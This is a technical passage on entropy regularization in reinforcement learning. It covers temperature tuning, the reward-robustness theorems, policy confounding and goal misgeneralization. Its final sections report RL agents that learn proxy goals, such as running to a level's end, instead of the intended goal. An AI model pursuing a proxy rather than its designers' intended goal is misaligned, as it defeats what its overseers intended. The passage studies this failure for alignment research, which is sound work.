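Normalizing the advantages (returns minus the baseline) can also change the effect of a fixed entropy bonus. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) describes an option in PPO code that divides the advantages by their standard deviation in each batch. In a problem with one state, two actions and fixed rewards, the gap between the normalized advantages is 1/√(p(1 − p)), whatever the original rewards, where p is the probability of one of the actions. The gap is 2 when the actions are equally likely and about 10 when the policy picks one of them 99% of the time. As the policy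 settles, the reward therefore pushes it more strongly toward the better action, relative to a fixed bonus. Anyone copying an entropy coefficient needs to copy the normalization settings too.

### Annealed and automatic temperature

Annealing starts with a high temperature and lowers it during training. The policy stays random while it has little data and can commit later, which limits the long-run loss of reward. But the protection against early commitment fades as the temperature falls, so if the policy still favours the wrong action when the temperature nears zero, nothing in the schedule corrects it.

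Automatic tuning sets a target for the entropy and lets the algorithm find the temperature. Haarnoja and colleagues maximize reward subject to a minimum average entropy:

maximize E[ Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) ] subject to E[ −log π(a_t|s_t) ] ≥ H̄

where H̄ is the target. The temperature becomes a Lagrange multiplier, in effect a price on falling short of the target. The algorithm adjusts it by gradient descent on

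J(τ) = E[ −τ log π(a|s) − τ H̄ ]

The slope of J is the current entropy minus the target, so with step size λ the update is

τ ← τ − λ (H_current − H̄)

The temperature τ rises when the policy is too deterministic and falls when it is too random. Programmers often update log τ rather than τ itself, which keeps τ positive.

With two actions worth 1 and 0 and a target entropy of 0.37, the temperature settles at about 0.5. If the rewards are ten times larger, it settles at about 5 and the policy is the same. Automatic tuning therefore removes the need to match the temperature to the reward scale. In Haarnoja and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, it worked about as well as choosing the temperature separately for each task. But it doesn't account for how much reward the randomness loses. With either set of rewards, the agent in the example picks the worse action 12% of the time, which lowers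 the average reward per choice by 0.12 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

For continuous actions, the usual entropy target is minus the number of action dimensions, such as −6 for a robot with six motors. Entropy can be negative here because it is calculated from probability density. If each motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, a target of −1 per motor equals the entropy of a uniform choice from an interval 0.37 wide, about 18% of the range. Haarnoja and colleagues typically use a Gaussian distribution, which centres the choices on one movement. The default target therefore mostly preserves small variations on that movement rather than several different plans. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests setting the target more conservatively, or adding a separate safety layer, when control errors could be dangerous.

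The target entropy can also change during training. Xu, Hu and colleagues proposed lowering it gradually in *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2021), because soft actor-critic performed poorly with discrete actions. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) also uses a falling target, together with a learned temperature.

A target for average entropy doesn't keep the policy random in any particular state. Haarnoja and colleagues let entropy vary between states so that the policy can be decisive where one action is clearly better. Suppose an episode has one important junction and 99 choices between two equally good actions. A policy that is random everywhere except at the junction has an average entropy of 0.686 nats. If the target is 0.5 nats, the average is above it, so the algorithm lowers the temperature even though the agent has committed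 completely at the junction. An engineer worried about one early choice should therefore track the entropy in that state.

### Effects on optimization

Entropy can help training even when the agent doesn't need to explore. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (*Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, 2018) tested this in a 5-by-5 grid with a large reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. They calculated the gradient exactly, so training had no sampling noise. About 25% of random initializations still led to the smaller reward, but none did when they added an entropy term that decayed over training.

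To find out why, they took a policy that had settled on the smaller reward and made small random changes to its parameters. None of the changes raised the return, but many improved the objective once it included entropy. They also measured the return along a straight line between the parameters of the two solutions. Under the original objective, a valley of poor policies separated them. Making the policy more random and adding an entropy term replaced the valley with a smooth path, which in some cases rose all the way to the better solution. Researchers call this effect smoothing the optimization landscape.

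The effect varied between tasks in Ahmed and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots. Instead of adding an entropy term, they directly set σ, the standard deviation of the policy's action noise. On the one-legged Hopper and two-legged Walker2d walking tasks, policies trained with more noise reached 2 to 8 times the final reward of policies trained with σ = 0.1. The best learning rate was also ten times higher at σ = 1 than at σ = 0.1. On a third task, HalfCheetah, the final rewards were similar at every noise level and the optimization landscape barely changed. Ahmed and colleagues averaged each curve over only five seeds, and they acknowledge that this limits fine comparisons.

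Andrychowicz and colleagues found less benefit in a much larger study, which trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robot tasks to compare over 50 design choices. To test regularizers, including entropy and several kinds of KL divergence, they sampled 4,000 configurations per task and trained three agents on each. Each configuration used no regularizer, a penalty or bonus with a fixed weight, or a constraint with an automatically adjusted weight.

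Andrychowicz and colleagues found that none of the regularizers helped significantly except on HalfCheetah, where all the constraints helped, especially the one on entropy. The exact threshold made little difference there. They suspect that the benefit came from the high initial weight, before the algorithm adjusted it. That fits the earlier finding that preventing commitment takes less exploration at the start of training.

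The two studies disagree even about HalfCheetah, but their methods differ. Ahmed and colleagues used REINFORCE and turned off the action noise when measuring performance. Andrychowicz and colleagues mainly used PPO and left the noise on, which puts more random policies at a disadvantage. They suggest that PPO's limits on policy changes and a careful choice of initial action noise had already provided much of the benefit of the regularizers. Their largest fixed entropy coefficient was only 0.003, so the study provides little evidence about strong bonuses. An engineer using PPO should probably check the initial action noise before adding an entropy term.

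Both studies measured return on tasks without a competing proxy goal, so they bear only on the claim about delay.

### Random actions and directed exploration

An entropy term keeps an agent trying different actions, but it doesn't direct the agent toward what it has yet to learn. The entropy of a policy depends only on its action probabilities, so an action the agent has tried ten thousand times contributes as much as an equally likely action it has never tried.

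O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, show the problem with a bandit that has ten actions, one of them unknown. One known action earns 1, the other eight earn 0.999, and the unknown action earns either 2 or −2 with equal probability. Its reward is fixed throughout the game, so a single try reveals it. Compared with taking the best known action, that try loses at most 3 in reward, and if the unknown action earns 2, the agent gains an extra 1 on every later turn. Except in a very short game, the agent should try the unknown action immediately.

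Soft Q-learning uses only the unknown action's average value, which is 0. At a temperature of τ = 0.5, it picks the action about once in 67 turns, and at τ = 0.1, about once in 200,000. Raising the temperature makes the agent try the unknown action sooner, but also makes it waste more turns on the other inferior actions.

O'Donoghue and colleagues compare methods by their regret, which is how much less total reward a method is expected to earn than it would by always taking the best action. The ideal method has a regret of 1.5, however many actions there are. Thompson sampling, which picks a possible version of the world according to its probability and acts as if it were true, has a regret of 2. Soft Q-learning's regret grows in proportion to the number of actions, even at the best temperature.

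Another alternative, K-learning, changes soft Q-learning in two ways. It uses a set schedule for the inverse temperature β, and it adds a bonus to each action's estimated reward:

σ²β / (2n)

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, and σ is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. The bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience. In the ten-action example, it leads the agent to try the unknown action, and the regret is at most 2.2.

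The difference matters more when a reward requires a long sequence of actions. In DeepSea, another of the paper's tests, the agent moves down an N-by-N grid, going left or right at each step. Going right carries a small penalty, but the agent must do it every time to reach the only large reward, in the bottom right corner. An agent that moves at random succeeds with probability 1/2^N, or about one in a million when N is 20. Thompson sampling and K-learning performed well on larger grids, but soft Q-learning did not. The results with neural networks followed the same pattern.

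O'Donoghue and colleagues argue that a policy's action probabilities generally differ from the probabilities that each action is best. If a policy takes an action 12% of the time, that doesn't imply a 12% chance that the action is best. The confusion comes partly from the popular description of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) shows that it is mathematically equivalent to a form of such inference, which can make the policy's probabilities look like beliefs about which action is best. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that entropy-based methods work very well when exploration isn't the main difficulty, and leave open how well K-learning scales to large, complex problems.

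Directed exploration can find rewards that random actions would miss, but, like the four entropy terms, it can't distinguish the two goals in the original coin levels.

| Term | What it keeps random | What it cannot keep open |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Actions in the states the agent currently visits | A route whose only advantage is more choice later |
| Maximum-entropy return | Actions now and later, favouring states with more options | An untested action with a low estimated value, except by rare chance |
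| KL penalty to a fixed reference | Choices that the reference policy leaves random | Actions that the reference policy almost never takes |
| Entropy of visited states | Which places the agent reaches | Different actions that lead to the same place |

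## What the reward-robustness theorems guarantee

Several theorems guarantee that a regularized policy earns a minimum return even if the reward function changes after training, as long as the new reward belongs to a set called the robust set. Discovering that the supplied reward was wrong is much like having the reward change, so the theorems seem to protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. How much they protect depends on which reward functions are in the set.

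### A game against an imagined adversary

Take a single state in which action a earns r(a), and an agent with a KL penalty of weight τ towards a reference policy π₀. If the reference is uniform, the agent ends up with the same policy as under an entropy term. Now imagine an adversary who sees the agent's policy and then replaces the reward with

r′(a) = r(a) − Δr(a)

A positive Δr is a cut in reward and a negative one is a raise. An unrestricted adversary would cut every reward without limit, so the game needs a rule. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that a KL penalty corresponds to the rule

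Σ_a π₀(a) exp(β Δr(a)) ≤ 1

where β = 1/τ. They derive it from convex duality, but there is a shorter route for anyone who only wants to check the guarantee. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so for any policy π

Σ_a π(a) log( π₀(a) exp(β Δr(a)) / π(a) ) ≤ log Σ_a π₀(a) exp(β Δr(a)) ≤ 0

The last step is the adversary's rule. Splitting up the logarithm on the left and multiplying by τ gives

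Σ_a π(a) Δr(a) ≤ τ KL(π‖π₀)

The adversary therefore cannot lower the agent's expected reward by more than the KL penalty:

Σ_a π(a) r′(a) ≥ Σ_a π(a) r(a) − τ KL(π‖π₀)

The right-hand side is what a regularized agent maximizes. The adversary can reduce the agent's reward to exactly this value by choosing Δr(a) = τ log(π(a)/π₀(a)), which lowers the reward of actions that the policy takes more often than the reference does and raises the reward of those it takes less often. Maximizing reward minus a KL penalty is therefore the same as choosing the policy with the highest worst-case reward in this game.

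The argument extends to many states. If the rule holds in every state and the dynamics stay the same, the inequality holds at every step, so the agent's discounted return under the new reward is at least its old return minus the discounted sum of its penalties.

Suppose two actions earn 1 and 0 in training, the reference is uniform, and τ = 2 (so β = 0.5), a high temperature for rewards of this size. The agent takes the first action 62% of the time and earns 0.62 on average. Its penalty is 0.06, so the guaranteed return is 0.56. The adversary's best reply cuts the first reward by 0.44 and raises the second by 0.56, making both actions worth 0.56.

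The worst-case reward against the optimal regularized policy always equalizes the actions in this way, leaving the agent no reason to prefer any of them. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this in a small grid where the agent gets 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping into water. In the square just left of the goal, the adversary cuts the reward for moving right and raises the rewards for moving up or down towards the water. A strongly regularized agent withstood larger cuts than a weakly regularized one, but its guaranteed return was lower.

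### Eysenbach and Levine's theorem and experiments

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, had earlier proved a similar result for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning itself. They assume finite rewards and a policy that gives every action some probability. At a temperature of 1, the policy's expected reward plus entropy then equals its lowest expected reward over all functions r′ that satisfy

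E_π[ Σ_t log Σ_a exp( r(s_t,a) − r′(s_t,a) ) ] ≤ ε

When actions are continuous, an integral replaces the inner sum. The limit ε applies to the total over an episode, averaged over the states that the policy visits, so the adversary can make large changes in a few states and offset them elsewhere. The paper states the theorem with a positive ε, but the equality requires ε to be zero, since a positive ε would let the adversary cut every reward a little further.

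To test the theorem, Eysenbach and Levine trained agents on four simulated control tasks and evaluated them on the worst-case reward, which is r(s,a) − log π(a|s). They compared soft actor-critic with SVG-0, a standard algorithm that also trains a stochastic policy but has no entropy term. Both did well on the ordinary reward, but only soft actor-critic did well on the worst-case reward.

This result follows almost by construction, because the expected worst-case reward is reward plus entropy, which soft actor-critic maximizes. The experiment confirms that the algorithm optimizes its own objective better than an algorithm that ignores entropy. It doesn't test either policy on a reward that a designer might have intended.

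Their other experiments are more informative, but they changed the environment instead of the reward. In one, a simulated robot had to put a peg in a hole. For each trained policy, the researchers searched for the shift in the hole's position that reduced its performance most. The standard and maximum-entropy policies both succeeded nearly every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy still solved the task, and at larger shifts neither did. The standard policy always took the same route to the hole, while the maximum-entropy policy used many.

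In another task, the robot pushed a puck to a goal, and the researchers placed an obstacle in the way after training. The standard policy almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy policy often went round it. A test in a two-dimensional maze showed that adding noise to a finished policy is a poor substitute for maximum-entropy training. A standard policy with added noise could get round a new obstacle, but it also strayed into areas with a large penalty. The maximum-entropy policy had learned to act precisely near those areas and more randomly elsewhere.

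The benefits appeared only at relatively large entropy coefficients. Policies trained with different coefficients all did well when the puck was left alone, but when the researchers moved it partway through an episode, only the policy with the largest coefficient coped with bigger displacements. What counts as large depends on the task. The maximum-entropy coefficient was 0.01 in the obstacle experiment and 10 in a robot button-pressing experiment. A small entropy bonus added to help exploration can't be relied on to provide this kind of robustness.

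### Why the training reward was missing from the robust set

Eysenbach and Levine warn that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is not "robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on". They make the remark about changes in dynamics. Their guarantee there concerns a reward r, but the agent has to train on a more pessimistic one,

(1/T) log r(s,a) + H(s′|s,a)

where T is the length of the episode and the second term is the entropy of the next state. The formula requires positive rewards, and computing the second term generally requires a model of the environment.

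The robust set of rewards is equally odd because it leaves out the training reward. In the two-action example, the policy's entropy is 0.66, so its expected reward plus entropy bonus is 0.62 + 2 × 0.66 ≈ 1.95. The theorem guarantees a return of at least 1.95 for every reward in the set. The training reward is never more than 1, so it can't be in the set.

With a finite number of actions, the set contains only reward functions that assign every action more than the training reward. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledged in their 2019 paper that these rewards are "easier" than the original. Raising the temperature makes the set smaller, because the rewards have to rise further to match the larger entropy bonus. If the rewards for both actions rise equally, each has to rise by 0.35 at τ = 0.5 and by 1.39 at τ = 2. Taken literally, this result implies that more entropy regularization would make a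 policy less robust to changes in reward.

Brekelmans and colleagues remove both oddities by replacing the entropy term with a KL penalty towards a uniform reference. With n actions, this subtracts τ log n from the objective, which doesn't affect the choice of policy. In the example, it lowers the guarantee from 1.95 to 0.56 and shifts every reward in the set down by 1.39. The training reward then satisfies the rule exactly, since Δr = 0 makes the sum equal to 1. The set now grows as the temperature rises, and it includes rewards that are lower than the training reward for some actions.

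The correction matters when quoting the theorem because the KL version gives a figure that engineers can compare with the training reward. The entropy version appears to guarantee a higher return, but the guarantee covers only rewards that are higher by at least the same amount.

In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove a related result for any regularizer that makes the objective a concave function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. They show that the regularized policy is optimal in the ordinary sense for some worst-case reward. For an entropy term this is weaker than it sounds, because the worst-case reward makes all actions equally good, so every other policy is optimal for it too. In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) start instead from the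 reward errors the designer wants to guard against and derive the matching regularizer. They also point out that regularizing the policy accounts for uncertain rewards but not for uncertain dynamics, which require a further term that depends on the value function.

### Which proxy errors the set includes

Suppose that the first action serves a proxy and the second serves the intended goal. The supplied reward is flawed and pays (1, 0), while the reward that the designers should have written is (0, 1). Going from one to the other means a cut of 1 for the first action and a raise of 1 for the second. With a uniform reference, the sum in the adversary's rule is

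½ (e^β + e^(−β)) = cosh β

which exceeds 1 for every positive β. The swapped reward is therefore outside the robust set at every temperature.

The set can also include a reward that favours the second action more strongly. At β = 0.5, the reward (0, 2.1) gives ½(e^0.5 + e^(−1.05)) = 0.9993, just within the limit. The policy (0.62, 0.38) earns 0.38 × 2.1 = 0.79 under this reward, so the guarantee of 0.56 holds. But choosing between the actions with equal probability would earn 1.05, and always taking the second action would earn 2.1.

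The rule also limits how far any single reward can fall. The other action's exponential term is always positive, so ½ exp(β Δr) must be less than 1. Each cut must therefore be smaller than (log 2)/β, or 0.69τ. The next table shows how the guarantee changes with the temperature when the training rewards are (1, 0).

| Temperature τ | Share of the first action | Guaranteed return | Limit on the cut to either reward | Second reward needed if the first falls to 0 |
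|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Over 99.99% | 0.93 | 0.07 | None is enough |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.72 | 0.35 | None is enough |
| 2 | 62% | 0.56 | 1.39 | About 2.09 |
| 10 | 52% | 0.51 | 6.93 | About 1.11 |

At the two lower temperatures, the set contains no reward function under which the first action is worthless. It includes such functions only at temperatures above 1.44, where the agent gives up at least a third of the reward it could earn in training. Raising the temperature further brings the required second reward closer to 1 but never all the way. Meanwhile, the policy approaches an even split, which can be shown without a theorem to earn 0.5 under either reward.

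Jensen's inequality also gives a general reason why the swapped reward is excluded. The rule can hold only if the average of Δr under the reference policy is zero or negative, and strictly negative if Δr differs between actions. Every reward function in the set, apart from the training reward itself, therefore gives the reference policy a higher average reward than the training reward does. A swap leaves that average unchanged, so the swapped reward is not in the set.

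The guarantee doesn't cover a simple loophole either. Suppose the supplied reward is correct except that it is too high for one action, a flaw a policy can exploit. Correcting it lowers that one reward and changes nothing else, so the average falls. The correct reward is therefore outside the set, however small the error and however high the temperature. Averaging the budget over states doesn't help, because no reward elsewhere rises to offset the cut.

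Whether a reward is in the set also depends on its overall level, which has no bearing on which action is better. At τ = 2, the reward (0.25, 1.25) is in the set and (0, 1) is not, although both favour the second action by the same margin. For rewards outside the set, an adjusted guarantee still holds in the one-state problem:

expected new reward ≥ regularized objective − τ log Σ_a π₀(a) exp(β Δr(a))

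For the swapped reward this gives 0.56 − 0.24 = 0.32, and the policy actually earns 0.38. An unregularized policy that always takes the first action would earn nothing. Randomness helps here only because the agent sometimes takes the other action, and doing so loses the same 0.38 if the supplied reward was right.

The choice of reference policy can make the guarantee much weaker. In general, the guarantee covers only cuts to an action's reward that are smaller than τ log(1/π₀(a)). The reference policy in the lever example pulls the first lever 97% of the time, so the guarantee covers cuts of less than 0.03τ to that lever's reward. For a lever that the reference policy pulls 1% of the time, it covers cuts of up to 4.6τ. If the reference policy already follows a proxy most of the time, the guarantee covers almost no excess in the proxy's reward.

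### Training for a list of possible rewards

The designer can shape the robust set by choosing the training reward. Eysenbach and Levine show in the 2021 paper that for any collection of reward functions, there is some training reward whose maximum-entropy policy has the best possible worst case over the collection. Finding that training reward exactly requires knowing the policy in advance, so they propose an approximation in which the designer lists the candidate rewards, searches for training rewards whose robust sets contain all of them, and picks the one with the highest guarantee.

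They tried this on ten five-action bandits, each with five randomly drawn candidate rewards. On average, the method's worst-case return was 91% of the best achievable. A uniformly random policy got 60%. A policy that chose the action with the highest minimum reward across the candidates got 56%.

If the candidate rewards are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a uniform reference and τ = 2, the method trains the agent on a reward of 0.44 for each action. The resulting policy chooses evenly between them. Its guaranteed return is 0.44, and its actual return is 0.5 whichever candidate is correct.

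This handles the swapped reward better than raising the temperature on (1, 0), which only approaches the same policy. But it works because the designer thought of the second candidate and put it on the list, and a designer can't do that for a proxy that nobody suspected.

### An unknown goal and repeated tries

The 2019 paper also considers an agent that doesn't know its goal, this time without an adversary. In one of Eysenbach and Levine's examples, a physician is unsure what illness a patient has. The physician prescribes a treatment, and if it fails, the patient returns a week later for another. The aim is to minimize the number of visits.

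Suppose there are several possible goals, that goal i is the right one with probability p_i, and that the agent attempts goal i with probability π_i on every try, regardless of what it tried before. If goal i is right, the agent needs 1/π_i tries on average. The overall average is

Σ_i p_i / π_i

To minimize this, use a multiplier λ as in the derivation of the soft-optimal policy:

−p_i/π_i² + λ = 0

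So π_i must be proportional to the square root of p_i. If the agent believes that the first of two goals is right with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, the square roots are in the ratio 2 to 1. The best policy attempts the first goal two-thirds of the time and needs 0.8/(2/3) + 0.2/(1/3) = 1.8 tries on average.

| Rule for choosing | Average number of tries | Chance of success if there is only one try |
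|---|---|---|
| Always the first goal | Infinite | 80% |
| In proportion to belief (0.8, 0.2) | 2 | 68% |
| In proportion to its square root (0.67, 0.33) | 1.8 | 60% |
| Evenly | 2 | 50% |
| First goal, then the second if it fails | 1.2 | 80% |

A fixed choice does worst when tries continue until one succeeds, because it has a 20% chance of never succeeding. Here a random policy is better than any policy that always makes the same choice, and this is the closest the robustness literature comes to a formal argument for keeping a goal open.

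The argument holds only if the agent gets another attempt after each failure, failures do no lasting harm, and something recognizes success and stops the process. With only one attempt, always pursuing the likelier goal is best, and the square-root policy reduces the chance of success from 80% to 60%.

The result also assumes an agent with no memory. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that this assumption is strong, but consider it realistic when failing at one task gives no information about what the true task might be. In the two-goal example, however, one failure reveals the true goal. An agent that remembers the failure can switch to the other goal and needs only 1.2 tries on average, without any randomness.

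Maximum-entropy training produces the square-root policy if the temperature is 1 and the reward for attempting goal i is ½ log p_i. In the example, the rewards would be −0.11 and −0.80. The reward therefore has to reflect the designer's uncertainty already. In longer tasks, some policy must also be able to produce the required mixture of behaviour. Eysenbach and Levine concede that their general proof doesn't provide a way to find the reward.

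They suggest, on a looser reading, that any maximum-entropy policy minimizes the number of tries for *some* set of beliefs, and that this could explain why such methods do well under uncertainty. Those beliefs are proportional to the square of the policy's probabilities. For the training rewards (1, 0), the policy at τ = 2 is best for an agent that gives the first action a 73% chance of being right. At τ = 0.5 the figure is 98%, although only the temperature has changed and nothing more is known about the goal.

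### What carries over to an unknown proxy error

An engineer can calculate the guaranteed return without knowing the true reward, because it depends only on the training return and the KL penalty. But checking whether the guarantee applies requires comparing the true reward with the supplied one in every relevant state. The theorems are therefore useful mainly when the engineer knows something about the form of the error in the supplied reward, even if not its details.

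Randomness is a good hedge only if other actions become more valuable when the favoured action's reward turns out to be too high. If each reward could instead be wrong by up to some amount δ, independently of the rest, the worst case for every policy is that all rewards are δ lower. That lowers every policy's reward by the same amount per step, so the policy with the best worst case is the one that maximizes the supplied reward, with no entropy term. The robust set assumes this kind of link between rewards by requiring the adversary to raise some rewards when it cuts others, and the required increase is larger than a simple exchange between a proxy and the intended goal would provide.

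The theorem still applies when a policy learns a proxy under a correct reward, but it guarantees only a minimum return, which does not show which goal the policy has learned. In the original coin levels, rewarding the coin is equivalent to rewarding the right-hand end, so both reward functions are in the robust set at any temperature. A policy that seeks the coin and a policy that runs to the right get the same return and meet the same guarantee.

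Moving the coin changes the levels, which the reward theorems hold fixed, and leaves the reward function unchanged. The peg experiment is a closer comparison because its target also moved. A policy that reached the hole by many routes could still find it when the hole was moved 2 cm. But that robustness had a limited range, and no proxy goal competed with getting the peg into the hole. Random variation in an agent's path might carry it into a coin placed just off its usual rightward route, but would not make it turn back for a coin it had already passed.

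## Which cues and goals the policy learns

A policy can earn full reward throughout training while relying on a cue that fails elsewhere. Sometimes the policy's own routine makes an irrelevant observation look informative. In other cases, such as the coin game, the proxy works in every training level whatever the policy does. An entropy term can sometimes prevent the cues that come from routine, but it can do little when the levels themselves contain the proxy.

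### False cues from the policy's own routine

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) uses the term policy confounding for a false correlation between observations and reward that exists only because the agent's policy repeats the same routine. In its main example, a grid task called the Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, then moves right through a maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for each step. The agent can remember past observations and always sees its own location.

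An agent that wanders through the maze has to remember the signal. If it instead always takes the upper route after a green signal and the lower route after a purple one, its location reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward. But if something then pushes it from the upper route to the lower one, its location indicates the wrong goal.

To test whether agents learn this habit, Suau and colleagues trained them with PPO and tested them in a copy of the maze with ice in the middle, which makes the agent slip between the upper and lower routes. The return in the icy maze, averaged over 10 runs, rose at first, then fell once the agents had committed to their routes.

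The researchers also switched the signal in the agent's memory and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly affected the agent's choice near the goals. By 100,000 steps, the agent had stopped using this correct cue there, and the signal affected only its first move.

This differs from lock-in on a worse action, because both routes are optimal in the training maze. More data from the same routes wouldn't correct the habit, since the location is a correct cue every time.

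### How much straying it takes

To unlearn the habit, the agent needs experience of places where the false cue is wrong. In the T-Maze, a single stray step can provide it. If the agent has a 5% chance of straying on each step, it has a 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30%, chance of straying at least once in seven steps. Not every stray step crosses to the other route, but many episodes will contain a useful counterexample.

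Other tasks require several mistakes in a row. In Key2Door, the agent must collect a key near the left end of a corridor and open a door at the right end. It normally has the key by the time it nears the door, so it can learn to keep going right from there without checking for the key. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) uses a version in which the agent starts at location 2 and the habit fails if it reaches location 6 without the key. The quickest way to do that is four wrong moves in a row. If each step has a 5% chance of a wrong move, the chance of four in a row is 0.05^4, or 1 in 160,000.

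Suau calculated how often an agent at location 6 lacks the key under policies with different amounts of randomness. The agent has two actions, left and right, so the probability of the best action determines each policy's entropy.

| Probability of the best action | Entropy | Share of visits to location 6 without the key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 16.8% |
| 60% | 0.67 | 6.9% |
| 70% | 0.61 | 1.8% |
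| 80% | 0.50 | 0.3% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.1% or less |

For the policy that takes the best action 80% of the time, only about 3 in 1,000 visits to location 6 show why the key matters. That policy has 72% of the maximum entropy, so an engineer who looked only at an entropy graph would think it was still exploring widely. Counting visits to states where two cues disagree is more informative than tracking entropy, if the engineer knows which cues to compare.

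### Which remedies worked

Suau and colleagues tried several ways of giving the agent more varied data. One was to train it with DQN, an off-policy algorithm that learns from a stored buffer of past experience. With a buffer of 100,000 experiences, DQN performed optimally in both the training and altered versions of the T-Maze, Key2Door and Diversion (where a roadblock forces the agent into a row it normally never visits). With only the latest 10,000 experiences, it developed the same habits as PPO because all of its data came from similar policies.

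Continued exploration fixed this in the T-Maze. In the original setup, the share of random actions fell from 100% to zero over the first 20,000 steps. When the researchers kept it at 10% until the end of training, the agent with the small buffer coped with the ice.

A habit of this kind usually forms after the policy has settled, so annealing the entropy temperature to zero removes the protection against it just when that protection becomes useful.

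For PPO, Suau and colleagues replaced 20% of the agent's actions with random ones. This prevented the decline in the T-Maze and helped in Diversion, but it didn't help in Key2Door, probably because the agent must make so many mistakes there to encounter a counterexample. The PPO agents already had an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01. The researchers chose random actions over a larger bonus because a bonus doesn't guarantee a fixed rate of exploration. Their results show that a coefficient of 0.01 failed to prevent these habits, but not what a larger one would do.

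A larger entropy bonus is more likely to work in the T-Maze than in Key2Door. The T-Maze has several equally short routes, and the bonus encourages the policy to use all of them, so the agent's location would no longer reveal the signal. The Key2Door corridor has only one shortest route, so every useful detour reduces the reward.

### Advantages and normalization

An easier remedy, reported in Suau's 2025 paper, is to train on advantages, A = Q − V, instead of Q-values, as most programmers already do. If the network has reduced the full state to a simpler summary Φ, such as the location alone, V is an average over all the situations that share that summary.

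Take one particular combination of full state and action, for example "at location 6 with the key, going right". Let P be its share of the agent's experience at that location, Q its value, and Q̃ the average value of all the other combinations there. Then

V(Φ) = P Q + (1 − P) Q̃

and subtracting this from Q gives

A = (1 − P)(Q − Q̃)

If a combination is very common, 1 − P is close to zero, and so is its advantage. Repeating it therefore hardly changes the policy, while a rare combination keeps nearly its full weight.

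Under the policy that takes the best action 90% of the time, going right at location 6 has a Q-value of 1 and an advantage of 0.006 with the key, and a Q-value of 0 and an advantage of −0.994 without it. An agent trained on Q-values therefore reinforces its routine at full strength every time and gets no update from the rare failure, which is weighted by its Q-value of zero. Training on advantages instead produces a large correction after the failure and almost no update from the routine.

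Q-values and advantages give the same gradient over a large enough sample, but the choice between them matters because real batches are small and may contain no counterexamples. This difference is closely related to the effect of a value baseline on committal behaviour, and Suau credits earlier work on that effect as a strong influence.

Suau tested this with PPO and REINFORCE on the same three tasks. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and altered versions, while agents trained on Q-values did badly in the altered ones. Larger batches helped the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-Maze. The entropy coefficient was 0.01 throughout, so entropy can't account for the difference between the two groups.

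The PPO agents in the 2023 experiments had also used advantages and still developed bad habits. Suau suspects this happened because most PPO code normalizes the advantages in each batch, which removes their scaling effect. Consistent with this, agents with normalized advantages failed in the altered Key2Door task. An engineer who suspects policy confounding should therefore try turning off normalization before raising the entropy coefficient. Changing both at once would make the result hard to interpret, because normalization also affects how strong a given entropy bonus is.

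All three tasks are small grids designed to expose the problem. Suau draws no conclusions about larger tasks and points out that using advantages doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the right cue.

### Proxies in the training levels

In the coin game, the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level however the agent behaves, so varying its routine doesn't break the correlation. Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three other games, all with a correct reward:

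- A mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner.
- An agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour instead of shape.
- An agent earned reward only for opening chests, and trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

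PPO trains an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. In the coin game, the actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to value the wall at the end of the level. The critic gave high values to positions there whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. An engineer therefore can't identify a policy's goal just by inspecting the critic.

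These agents trained with an entropy bonus of 0.01 and normalized rewards. The bonus didn't prevent goal misgeneralization, at least at that strength. A shortage of levels wasn't the cause either, since the default training set contained 100,000.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents missed it much less often, and higher percentages helped more. In the maze, performance also improved as the researchers enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

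### When two goals earn the same return

There is reason to doubt that a stronger entropy bonus would have fixed the coin agent, because the return and entropy it maximizes depend only on what the policy does in states that training can reach. Two policies could choose every action with the same probability in all of those states but differ outside them, where one would go back for a coin it had passed and the other would keep running. They would have the same return and the same entropy, so their scores on the training objective would be equal at every temperature.

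Langosco and colleagues call this underspecification. Goal misgeneralization is unavoidable unless the tendencies of the network and the training algorithm happen to match what the designers intended.

The argument applies only to states that training can't reach, and randomness can make new states reachable. In the T-Maze, a random step takes the agent to a place where the signal and the location conflict. In the original coin levels, random steps never lead to such a place, because the coin is always next to the end wall and touching it ends the episode.

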